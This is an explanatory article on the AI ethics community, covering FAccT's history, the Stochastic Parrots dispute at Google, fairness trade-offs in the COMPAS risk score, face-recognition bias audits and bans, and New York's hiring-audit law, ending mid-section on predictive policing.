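# The AI ethics community: fairness research, FAccT and the focus on present harms

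## How the AI ethics community began and who belongs to it

The AI ethics community is a loose network of researchers and advocates who study and contest the harms of AI systems already in use. Its members include computer scientists, lawyers, sociologists, journalists and campaigners. The harms range from biased decisions and surveillance to badly paid data work and the concentration of power in a few companies. In one typical case, a 2018 study found that face-analysis software misidentified dark-skinned women as much as 35% of the time and made almost no mistakes on white men, according to Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. An employer or police force that relied on this software would misidentify one group far more often than another. Companies usually call their work on such problems "responsible AI".

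A neighbouring field, AI safety, studies how to keep advanced AI systems under control and in line with human intentions. Much of that research is motivated by existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The AI ethics community gives priority to present harms, and the two groups have often disagreed over this.

### From a workshop to FAccT

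The community's main academic meeting began as a workshop in Montréal in December 2014, at the machine-learning conference then called NIPS and now NeurIPS. The organisers were responding to a 90-day review of big data that President Obama had called for at the start of that year. The resulting report warned that data-driven decisions could discriminate even where nobody intended it, and called for more technical expertise. In the workshop's description, NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, the organisers listed research questions about how a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) can stay accurate without discriminatory bias, what a meaningful formal definition of fairness would look like, and whether anyone can test an existing classifier for compliance with a policy. These questions treat discrimination as an engineering problem,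 something one can define, measure and reduce in a model, and the field kept this approach for years.

The workshop, FATML for short, was held annually and in February 2018 grew into a separate conference, FAT*, at New York University's law school. In a press release that January, the organisers said they expected over 450 attendees for 17 peer-reviewed papers and six tutorials. Funders included Google, Facebook Research and the MacArthur Foundation. The two best-paper awards went to a mathematical study of how much accuracy a classifier loses when it is made fairer, and a case study of a tool that helps staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screen calls about child maltreatment. The conference affiliated with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computing, in 2019, and took the name FAccT right after the 2020 meeting.

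FAccT returned to Montréal in 2026 for its ninth edition. The programme chairs of FAccT (2026) counted 985 full submissions, a record and 21% more than the year before, and accepted 325. By main area, 115 of the accepted papers were on evaluation, 78 on people's experiences of AI systems and interactions with them, 40 on power and practice, 32 on the development and deployment of systems, 30 on law and policy, and 30 on normative foundations, the moral groundwork of the field. The chairs also faced a newer problem. Some reviewers suspected authors of using language models to write text, which ACM's rules barred at the time, and enforcing the rule took time away from the substance of the papers.

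The most detailed study of the conference comes from people affiliated with it. In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) coded 224 papers from the first four meetings by topic, with more than one topic allowed per paper. Fairness was a topic in 69% of them, and transparency and accountability in 26% each. Most of the fairness papers compared outcomes across social groups, and few asked whether the procedure behind a decision was fair. Work on accountability mostly proposed auditing tools or industry standards, which amount to ways for companies to govern themselves, and rarely addressed regulation and enforcement. The papers also drew on a narrow range of data. Of the 75 that used an off-the-shelf dataset, 19% used one set of census records and 17% used records from COMPAS, a tool that scores US defendants' risk of reoffending. Only 23 papers used original empirical data.

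Laufer and colleagues also wrote to 918 authors, reviewers and organisers, of whom 60 answered. The respondents were few and self-selected, so their answers show that certain complaints exist but are weak evidence of how common they are. Some thought the conference failed to work with the communities that AI systems affect to address real problems. Others objected that authors would rather improve a technology than ask whether anyone should use it, that American values and vocabulary dominated, or that researchers from large technology companies held key positions. Of the 54 who described their politics, 67% chose "liberal" and nobody chose "conservative" or "libertarian". Respondents did rate the conference well for exposing them to other disciplines, at 3.95 out of 5.

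One respondent described a tension between people who see incremental change as progress and people for whom "the only meaningful progress will be revolutionary". This fairly describes the community's two main positions, which are to measure and correct bias, or to restrict the systems and their makers. The conference programme has leaned towards measurement. Law and policy makes up 9% of the 2026 papers, and Laufer and colleagues classed 10% of the earlier papers as law. The comparison is rough because the categories do not match exactly and some work on governance probably sits under "power and practice", but it gives little sign that growth has turned the conference towards law.

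### Books, institutes and affinity groups

Much of the community's argument came from books. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who had worked in finance, argued in *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) that secret scoring models, applied at scale, punish the poor and then help to make their own predictions come true. In *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), Safiya Umoja Noble started from the pornography that Google once returned for searches about Black girls, and argued that a search engine funded by advertising will reproduce racism and sexism while appearing to be a neutral reference tool. Virginia Eubanks argued in *Automating Inequality* (2018) that automated systems in American welfare, housing and child-protection agencies put poor people under scrutiny that richer people never face. In *Race After Technology* (2019), Ruha Benjamin gave the name "the New Jim Code" to technologies that look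 neutral or even benevolent but deepen racial hierarchy. Kate Crawford described AI in *Atlas of AI* (2021) as an extractive industry that runs on minerals, energy, cheap labour and other people's data.

Book writers and conference researchers sometimes studied the same system but asked different questions about it. In her book, published in January 2018, Eubanks gave a chapter to the Allegheny County screening tool and treated it as surveillance of poor families. A month later, FAT* gave its prize to a paper that examined how fairly the tool predicted risk. One of the tool's designers co-wrote the paper.

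Several institutes gave this work a permanent staff. Data & Society, which the researcher danah boyd started in New York in 2014 with money from Microsoft, employs mainly social scientists who study how people live and work with data-driven systems. Joy Buolamwini, the computer scientist who led the 2018 face-analysis study, founded the Algorithmic Justice League in 2016. The league is the most public-facing of these groups and combines audits with film, poetry and campaigning. AI Now, which Crawford and Meredith Whittaker launched at New York University in 2017, focuses on policy and the market power of the largest companies. All three rely heavily on foundations, and MacArthur and Ford are frequent donors.

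The affinity groups aimed instead to change who works in AI. Timnit Gebru, who wrote the face-analysis study with Buolamwini, has said that she counted six Black people among some 8,500 attendees at NIPS in 2016. The next year she and the computer scientist Rediet Abebe founded Black in AI, which aims, according to Satyanarayana's *Timnit Gebru* (2026), to increase the presence, inclusion, visibility and health of Black people in the field. Queer in AI grew out of gatherings at the same conference around the same time. Its founders wanted to end the isolation of queer researchers and draw attention to harms that others had overlooked, such as software that infers a person's gender from their face. Both groups are based on the idea that a field will be slow to notice harms to people who are missing from it.

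### The Stochastic Parrots paper and the Google departures

By 2020 Gebru was co-leading Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, a specialist in language and computer vision. The team was one of the most diverse in AI, and peers envied it for its critical work, MIT Technology Review (2020) reported. Gebru and Mitchell wrote a paper about large language models with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and several others, and the group submitted it to FAccT in October 2020. Large language models are systems trained to predict text from its context, and the best known at the time was OpenAI's GPT-3.

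In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked how big a language model should be allowed to get. They began with an earlier study, which estimated that training one translation model, including an automated search for the best design, released 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. It also estimated that a very small gain in translation quality, 0.1 points on the standard BLEU score, cost $150,000 in computing. Bender and colleagues' main concern was whether it was fair for people in the Maldives or flooded parts of Sudan to bear the environmental harm from ever larger English models when nobody was building comparable ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

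The figure of 284 tonnes was far too high. In a 2021 paper on the emissions of large models, David Patterson and colleagues at Google calculated that the search had released about 3 tonnes. The point about distribution does not depend on that number, though, and Bender and colleagues had noted that running a model for its users may in the long run use far more energy than training it.

Bender and colleagues also argued that a dataset drawn from the whole web does not represent everyone. Young people and people in rich countries have more access to the internet, crawling software misses some discussions, and filters then remove more. The remaining text overrepresents dominant views, including racist and misogynistic ones, and a model trained on it can amplify them. Nobody can check for this in a collection too large to describe. Bender and colleagues called the backlog of undocumented data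 "documentation debt" and recommended that developers build datasets only as large as they can document.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argued that language models manipulate the form of language without understanding it. The parrot of the title is a system that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. The paper warned that high benchmark scores could mislead researchers and draw effort away from work on real understanding. It also warned that readers tend to find meaning in fluent text whether or not any is there, so they may take synthetic text seriously, and extremists may use it. The claim about understanding has been the most disputed part of the paper. The paper ended with more modest recommendations: weighing environmental and financial costs first, curating data carefully, examining before development whether a project serves the people it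 affects, and looking for research directions other than building larger models.

Google's managers told Gebru in November 2020 to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, gave the company's reasons in an email to staff that Platformer published in full. He wrote that Google required two weeks for review, but the authors had shared the paper a day before its deadline, and it was approved and submitted before the reviewers responded. He also objected that the paper discussed the environmental impact of large models but disregarded later research showing much greater efficiency, and that it raised concerns about bias without considering recent work to reduce it.

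The emissions figure gives some support to the first objection, but the published version discusses compressed models, tools for measuring energy use and the "green AI" movement. The draft that Google reviewed may have differed, though probably not by much. VentureBeat quoted a line from the draft about language technology serving "those who already have the most privilege in society", which appears almost word for word in the published version.

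Gebru described the process very differently in an email, also published by Platformer, to an internal mailing list for women at Google and their allies. She wrote that she had sent the paper to more than 30 researchers for comment and had told the policy and public relations staff about it before she began writing. Then, at a meeting called with a couple of hours' notice, her manager's manager told her to retract the paper. She could not find out who had objected. A manager could only read her the criticism from a "privileged and confidential" document, and nobody answered her detailed reply. She also urged colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, because nobody in the leadership was accountable for results.

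How Gebru's employment ended is still disputed. Fortune (2020) reported that she told her superior Megan Kacholia she would resign after a transition period if Google did not address her concerns. Google replied that it would not meet her conditions and accepted her resignation with immediate effect, citing the email to the mailing list as behaviour unfit for a manager. Dean called this respecting "her decision to resign". VentureBeat reported that Gebru said she had never offered to resign, and most of the press wrote that Google had fired her. Both sides describe a conditional notice with the date left open. "Resignation" is a poor description of what happened, because Google turned that notice into a departure the same day.

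FAccT accepted the paper nine days later, according to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*. It appeared under four names, one of them "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether", an obvious pseudonym for Mitchell. In her slides for a later talk, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2022) also credited Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson, who are not on the published list. Counting Mitchell, that makes four people, which matches the number of Google co-authors Dean had said Gebru had in his email.

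Google researchers demanded that Dean and Kacholia apologise to Gebru and that the company publicly commit to academic integrity (Eidelson and Bergen, 2020). In January 2021, Mitchell used a script to search her corporate account for messages that might document discrimination against Gebru. Google locked the account, investigated for five weeks and dismissed her in February, saying she had copied thousands of files and shared them with outside accounts. Dean did not withdraw his criticism of the paper, but that month he told staff he was sorry for how he had handled Gebru's exit, and the company announced that it would grade executives on diversity goals, according to NDTV.

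Many in the community concluded that a company would not keep paying people to criticise its main product. Mitchell went to Hugging Face, a start-up that hosts openly shared models. Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in December 2021, a year after she left Google, with $3.7 million from the Ford, MacArthur and Rockefeller foundations, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundations. Unlike the older institutes, DAIR builds technology as well as criticising it, working with the communities concerned. In her interview with Satyanarayana, Gebru said that research funding had to come from somewhere other than corporations and the military, and gave as an example Te Hiku Media, a small New Zealand company that builds language-revitalisation tools on its own computing cluster. Relying on foundations is also risky, because a handful of donors support most of these institutes,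 and a change of priorities at two or three donors would affect nearly all of the institutes.

In September 2026 the Stockholm foundation Right Livelihood named Gebru a laureate of its award "for challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence" (*2026 Announcement*, 2026). Her memoir, *Deep Unlearning*, is due out in the United States in February 2027 and in Britain two weeks later.

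## The case for measuring bias and correcting it

Supporters of measurement argue that bias is easier to detect in software than in people. A judge or a hiring manager can favour one group for years without leaving evidence anyone could check. With a program, an outsider can run thousands of cases, count the mistakes for each group, publish the counts and press the maker to reduce them. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) defined accountability in much this way, as reporting an algorithm's performance for each group and actively working to close the gaps. Supporters also compare a flawed tool with the people who would otherwise decide, who have biases of their own. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) pointed to a large literature in which risk scores tend to be more accurate than professional judgement, and argued that "we should not abandon the data-driven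 approach on the basis of negative headlines."

### COMPAS and two definitions of a fair score

COMPAS is a risk score that made headlines, and its records later became a standard dataset at FAccT. People booked into jail answer a questionnaire, and the software turns their answers into a score from 1 to 10 for the risk that they will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained two years of scores for 18,610 people from Broward County, Florida, and matched them to court and jail records. It kept only the scores from before trial, because the county mainly used COMPAS to decide whom to release.

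ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the tool's errors across 7,214 defendants. ProPublica treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction that someone would reoffend, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. The false positive rate, the share of people who did not reoffend but were flagged, was 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, COMPAS had rated 48% of white defendants and 28% of Black defendants as low risk.

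Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, rejected the charge of bias. *Response to ProPublica*, published under the company's later name, Equivant, objected that ProPublica had chosen statistics that ignored the groups' different base rates. The base rate is the share of a group who reoffend, which in these data was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Northpointe preferred to use the positive predictive value, the share of flagged defendants who reoffended. This was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, so a judge could take the label to mean roughly the same risk for either group. Statisticians call this property predictive parity.

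Northpointe also complained that ProPublica had set the cut-off too low by grouping medium scores with high ones. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that the disparity was greater at the higher cut-off.

Both sides could be right, as Chouldechova showed with a short identity. Write p for the base rate, PPV for the positive predictive value, FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. Then:

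FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The first factor is the number of reoffenders for each person who does not reoffend. Multiplying it by the last factor leaves only the reoffenders the tool flags. The middle factor is the number of wrong flags for each correct one. The product of all three is therefore the number of wrong flags for each person who does not reoffend, which is the false positive rate.

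In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 people differ only in their base rates. A tool is equally reliable for both, with a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.6 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.4.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| People who do not | 500 | 700 |
| Correct flags | 300 | 180 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 120 |
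| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 ≈ 17% |

A member of group A who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in group B, although flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups. A designer could lower group A's false positive rate to 17% and keep the PPV at 0.6, but the tool would then miss 74% of the group's reoffenders instead of 40%. Chouldechova found a similar trade-off for COMPAS. To give Black defendants the same false positive rate as white defendants while keeping predictive parity, it would have to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders. She thought it might sometimes be better to give up predictive parity, for instance by setting a different cut-off for each group.

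The base rates account for most of the gap that ProPublica found. If white defendants had had the same PPV and the same rate of missed reoffenders as Black defendants, the identity would give them a false positive rate of 27%, still far below the 45% for Black defendants. That does not excuse the gap, because where a high score brings a harsher penalty, Black defendants who will not reoffend are penalized more on average than white defendants who will not. Chouldechova calculated that this difference in penalties is directly proportional to the gap in false positive rates. After adjustment for age, sex, prior record and type of charge, the odds of a high score among people who did not reoffend were still 1.7 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

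The base rates are also open to doubt. They are based on arrests, and many offenders are never caught. Chouldechova cited FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the data will exaggerate the difference between the groups. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a separate mistake in how ProPublica handled screening dates when building its dataset. The mistake raised the overall reoffending rate to 45.1%, compared with 36.2% in a corrected sample. Correcting it hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds, but the predictive values that Northpointe relied on are less certain.

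Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for tools that give each person a probability. They set three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** of the people who get a score of 30%, about 30% reoffend, and this holds in each group separately.
- **Balance for the negative class:** people who do not reoffend get the same average score in both groups.
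- **Balance for the positive class:** people who do reoffend get the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold together only if the tool predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. With equal base rates, even a useless tool that gives everyone the same score meets all three. Settling for approximate fairness does not help much, because Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that data which come close to meeting all three conditions must come close to one of these two cases.

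COMPAS's predictions are far from perfect. In ProPublica's data, it ranked a defendant who reoffended as riskier than one who did not about 64% of the time. Replacing the software with a judge would not solve the problem either, because the theorem covers any method of assigning risk, including human judgement. Somebody has to choose which inequality to accept, on grounds other than mathematics.

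### The objection that fairness belongs to institutions

Some of the sharpest criticism of this work came from people who had done it themselves. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argued that fairness is a property of courts and workplaces, and that researchers are mistaken to treat it as a property of the software used there. The paper described five "traps" and illustrated most of them with risk scores in the criminal courts.

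In the framing trap, researchers leave people out of the model. A vendor may guarantee that its thresholds keep racial disparities below some limit, but judges often depart from the recommendation. If they do so more readily for some defendants than for others, the guarantee may be worthless. In the ripple effect trap, researchers forget that a tool also changes the people who use it. A judge may defer to a score because it looks rigorous. At sentencing, a judge who has a score for dangerousness may neglect aims that have no score, such as rehabilitation.

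Selbst and colleagues called the reduction of fairness to a formula the formalism trap. Comparing outcomes, for example, leaves out how an employer reached a decision, which also matters legally. Hiring and criminal justice also call for different priorities, because a résumé screen that passes a few weak candidates only leads to some extra interviews, while a false positive in a criminal court can keep someone in jail. A "fair" module built for hiring may therefore do harm in a court, which they called the portability trap. The last is the solutionism trap, in which a team that starts from the software never gets to ask whether anyone should build it.

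An institution can therefore be unjust even when its scores have equal error rates. A court could use such a score to jail people who missed an earlier hearing because they had no transport. Some of the five traps weaken the case for measurement more than others. The framing trap supports measuring more, since researchers can compare judges' decisions as well as the scores the judges saw. The solutionism trap is harder to answer, because measuring error rates cannot settle whether a court should predict crime at all.

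In *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019) defended formal methods against criticism. Two of the co-authors, Kleinberg and Raghavan, had proved the theorem on risk scores. The paper conceded that computing cannot solve injustice by itself, but argued that it could play four smaller roles.

Measuring bias helps diagnose it. Audits show how large a problem is and where it occurs, and a definition of fairness can help find unequal treatment even if satisfying it would not make a system just. Formalising a goal also forces people to state exactly what they want. Some pretrial tools combine the risk that a defendant will miss a hearing with the risk that they will flee or hurt someone, which makes a forgetful person look dangerous. Critics can attack that choice because the designers had to write it down. Abebe and colleagues gave a second example, subsidies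 for families at risk of a financial shock. Minimising the number of families who get into trouble and protecting the worst-off family are both reasonable aims, yet in some cases they rank the families in exactly opposite order of priority.

Abebe and colleagues called the third role "rebuttal" and used the impossibility result as an example. The result shows a limit of all risk scores, which no audit of a single product could do, and so gives an argument to people who want courts to stop using them. The fourth role is to draw attention to older problems. Many people who would never read a book about poverty policy will read one about the algorithms that administer it, as Eubanks's readers did.

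Abebe and colleagues also admitted that measurement can backfire. US regulators treat it as a warning sign if an employer selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of another, and some employers now aim for that ratio and neglect other kinds of discrimination. A complaint that a surveillance tool is inaccurate can lead its maker to build a more accurate one, which does not help people who object to the surveillance itself. These concessions narrow the dispute considerably. Abebe and colleagues defended measurement as evidence, and their argument does not support a vendor who advertises a score as fair because it passes one test.

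### Gender Shades and the effect of naming companies

Risk scores affect who receives penalties and opportunities. Other systems do harm by working worse for some people. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023), a review of 172 publications and frameworks, lists this as a separate category, "quality-of-service" harm. Gender Shades, a 2018 study of face-analysis systems, is the standard example of measuring it.

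Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, a narrower task than recognising who the person is. Existing test sets were of little use because lighter-skinned faces made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of another. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden, countries they chose for the high share of women in their parliaments. A dermatologist assigned the final skin types on a six-point medical scale, which they then grouped into "lighter" and "darker".

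| Company | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The three programs had overall accuracies between 88% and 94%, so a buyer who saw only those figures would have missed the problem. Splitting the results by sex alone or by skin type alone would also have hidden much of it. Buolamwini and Gebru found the same pattern in the South African portraits alone, which were consistent in quality and included both lighter and darker faces. This suggests that the pattern was not caused by the greater variation in pose and lighting among the Rwandan and Senegalese portraits. The study was limited by the programs' recognition of only two sexes. It also used well-lit official portraits, which are easier to classify than most pictures, so errors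 in ordinary use were probably higher.

The companies received the results in December 2017, about two months before the public did. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that all three had released new versions. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft and from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++. IBM made less progress and still had a gap of almost 17 points. The companies did not have the test photographs, so they could not simply have tuned their programs to those images.

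Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first study had not named. Amazon's program misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%. Amazon's error rate in 2018 was about the same as those of IBM and Face++ before the audit, which suggests that publicity led the named companies to improve. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so it is unknown whether they had improved too, and five companies are too few to rule out other explanations.

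The best evidence on bias in face recognition comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that tests vendors' algorithms. In 2019 NIST reported that the rate of false positives, where an algorithm matches photographs of two different people, often varied between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In good-quality photographs submitted with applications, false positive rates were highest for West African, East African and East Asian people. The rate of false negatives, where an algorithm fails to match two photographs of the same person, usually varied by a factor of less than 3.

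Accuracy has improved greatly since then, and one of the main risks now is that agencies keep using old versions. But gaps remain, and the table in NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, which the agency last updated in March 2025, still shows how each algorithm's errors vary by age, sex and race. Even a small false positive rate can matter a great deal when police compare one face with millions. On the related task of estimating age, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported in May 2026 that the company Innovatrics had cut its average error for East African men and women to below 3.5 years.

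A human check on each face recognition match is a weak safeguard. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* explains that the software is often more accurate than people and tends to fail on the hard cases that people also get wrong.

Correction has worked better for faces than for risk scores, and the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues helps to explain why. A good enough program can find the right answer for a photograph, so developers can approach the theorem's exception for perfect prediction and reduce every group's errors together. Nobody can predict reoffending nearly as well, so a designer who reduces one disparity will usually increase another. Whether police should use accurate face recognition is a separate question, and several American cities have decided that they should not.

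### Model cards, datasheets and New York's audit law

Outside audits reach only a few products, so researchers also tried to make developers publish their own measurements. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues proposed a short document to accompany every trained model. It states who built the model, what it is for and which uses are out of scope, describes the training and test data, and lists known limits and ethical concerns. Above all, it reports performance separately for each relevant group and for combinations of groups, such as darker-skinned women. *Datasheets for Datasets*, which Gebru and colleagues first circulated in 2018, proposes a similar document for datasets. It records why the creators made the dataset, who paid for it, what it contains and leaves out, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, whether people consented,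 which uses to avoid, and who maintains it.

Both documents are templates, and developers choose which sections to fill in. Weixin Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face in 2024. Fewer than half of the models on the site had a card, but those models accounted for about 90% of downloads. Developers usually described the training, but fewer than one card in five had anything under evaluation or limitations, where a reader would look for unequal performance.

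Dataset documentation is similarly uneven. In a 2024 study of 7,433 dataset cards on the same site, Xinyu Yang and colleagues found that 86% of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets had every suggested section, compared with 7.9% of those for datasets with no downloads. Much of the documentation for popular releases still omits results by group, which it was mainly meant to provide.

New York City went further and made audits compulsory. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, applies to employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. These employers must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool in advance. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" by dividing each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. If a tool advances 50% of men and 35% of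 women, the ratio for women is 0.7.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool, subject to ordinary discrimination law. The ratio also compares only how often candidates from each group are selected, so it would not reveal whether a tool wrongly rejects good candidates from one group more often than from another, the kind of disparity ProPublica found in COMPAS. The city's rules cover a tool only if it replaces human discretion or outweighs every other criterion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does.

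*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer with no report may have decided that its software falls outside the law's definition.

The city's enforcement has been weak. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had received two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. When the auditors called the city's 311 helpline to complain about a hiring tool, operators misdirected most of the calls.

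This record is evidence against Local Law 144 more than against audits in general. Buolamwini and Gebru chose their own test, named the companies and ranked them. Under the New York law, the employer picks and pays the auditor, decides whether the law applies, and has little to fear from a bad result. Enforcement depends largely on complaints from job applicants, who seldom know why they were rejected.

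## The case for restricting AI and the power of its makers

The community's other main camp holds that nobody should build or use certain systems, however accurate they are, because the harm comes from who controls them. Even perfect enforcement of New York's audit law would not satisfy its members. In a 2018 essay, *The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum warned that collecting more people's data to correct a face recognition program can expose those people to more surveillance. EFF, an American digital-rights group, also objects to face recognition because people cannot leave their faces at home or replace them as they would a stolen password.

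The argument extends to the companies that make AI. In *AI Harms Are Already Here* (2023), Data & Society rejected further self-regulation and objected that "a handful of private actors" could set the direction of AI for everyone. It wanted laws based on people's rights, with real powers of enforcement. That October, in Human Rights Watch's *US* (2023), 87 organisations asked Congress to focus on existing harms, including wrongful arrests and faulty benefits systems.

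### Facial recognition bans and company pledges

The camp's best-known campaign began in San Francisco, which in May 2019 became the first US city to ban its police and other departments from using facial recognition (Mehrotra 2019, *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*). By 2026 more than 20 American jurisdictions had banned police use, according to Yu and Wessler, lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*. Portland, Oregon, also banned private businesses from using it. According to Kohne and Kocsis (2020), in *Portland City Council Passes Strongest Ban on Facial Recognition in US*, the council wanted people to keep their anonymity in public places, and more accurate systems would only make that harder.

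Many facial recognition bans are weaker than they look. The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021) examined 17 of them and found six cities where officials said loopholes let police use results obtained by others. In March 2024, San Francisco voters passed Proposition E, which loosened the city's controls on police surveillance. The campaign group Secure Justice is now suing the city for allegedly violating what remains of its ban, according to *What happened to SF's privacy culture?* (2026) in 48 Hills, a local outlet critical of police surveillance.

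Three large companies pledged to restrict facial recognition within four days of each other in June 2020, during the protests over the police murder of George Floyd. Meyer (2020) reported in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance* that IBM told Congress it would stop offering "general purpose" facial recognition. Amazon announced in *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* that it would pause police use of its program for a year to give Congress time to write rules. Vanian (2020) reported in *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police* that Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to US police until a national law "grounded in human rights" existed.

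IBM's promise sounded the most sweeping and has held up the worst. In 2023 it signed a £54.7 million contract with the British Home Office for a biometrics platform that would let police match a photograph against a database of faces. Wilding pointed out in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* that IBM itself had called this kind of matching the type most likely to be used for mass surveillance. The company replied that the platform searches for suspects and cannot scan crowds on video.

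Amazon made its pause indefinite in 2021, and it remains in the service terms that AWS, its cloud division, updated in May 2026. The pause covers only police departments that compare faces in criminal investigations, and it exempts searches for missing people. When the FBI turned out to be using Rekognition, an Amazon spokesperson told Computer Weekly that nothing the government had disclosed showed a violation. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* still rules out any use by or for US state and local police. It also prohibits police anywhere in the world from identifying people in real time through body-worn or dashboard cameras. Neither pledge stopped specialist vendors such as Clearview AI from selling to police.

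### The police case and the wrongful arrests

London's Metropolitan Police make the fullest case for live facial recognition. Their cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people, and an officer reviews each alert before anyone acts on it. The force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024, and 12 false alerts from more than three million faces scanned in one year, none of which led to an arrest. The court found that the force's policy complied with human rights law. The force also claims the support of 80% of Londoners.

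Some of this evidence is weaker than it sounds. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that fixed cameras in Croydon led to over 170 arrests in six months and that local crime fell by 10.5%, but a comparison with the previous year cannot show that the cameras caused the fall. Liang (2026) reported in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that a trial by London's rail police cost £320,000, scanned more than 500,000 faces and led directly to no arrests. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black. Ten is a small sample, but Black people make up only about 13.5% of London's population. Where police used the cameras and who was on the watchlist may explain some of the disparity.

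American police more often search a large database for someone who resembles a suspect in a photograph. The likely error is therefore to match the suspect to an innocent lookalike, whom a witness may then pick out of a line-up. Yu and Wessler count 14 people whom US police are publicly known to have wrongly arrested this way, at least seven of them after such a line-up. Maryland police relied on a false match to obtain warrants for Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland. She spent six months in jail.

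The true number is probably higher, since police do not always disclose that they used the software. No one knows the error rate per search either. New York's police alone ran more than 22,000 searches between 2016 and 2019, according to Ban the Scan's *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*.

Procedural rules could prevent many of these arrests. Under a court settlement, Detroit's police may no longer seek a warrant based only on a facial recognition match and a photo line-up, and Indiana has passed a similar law. London's low error rate also weakens the claim that the technology is too inaccurate to use. But some people object to police scanning three million faces to find a few wanted people, however low the error rate.

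### Predictive policing and the Dutch benefits scandal

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to tell police where to patrol. In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested a published algorithm from the vendor PredPol on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. Health surveys suggested drug use was fairly even across the city, but police had recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in some poor, mostly non-white neighbourhoods as elsewhere. The algorithm would have sent officers back to those neighbourhoods and targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white ones.

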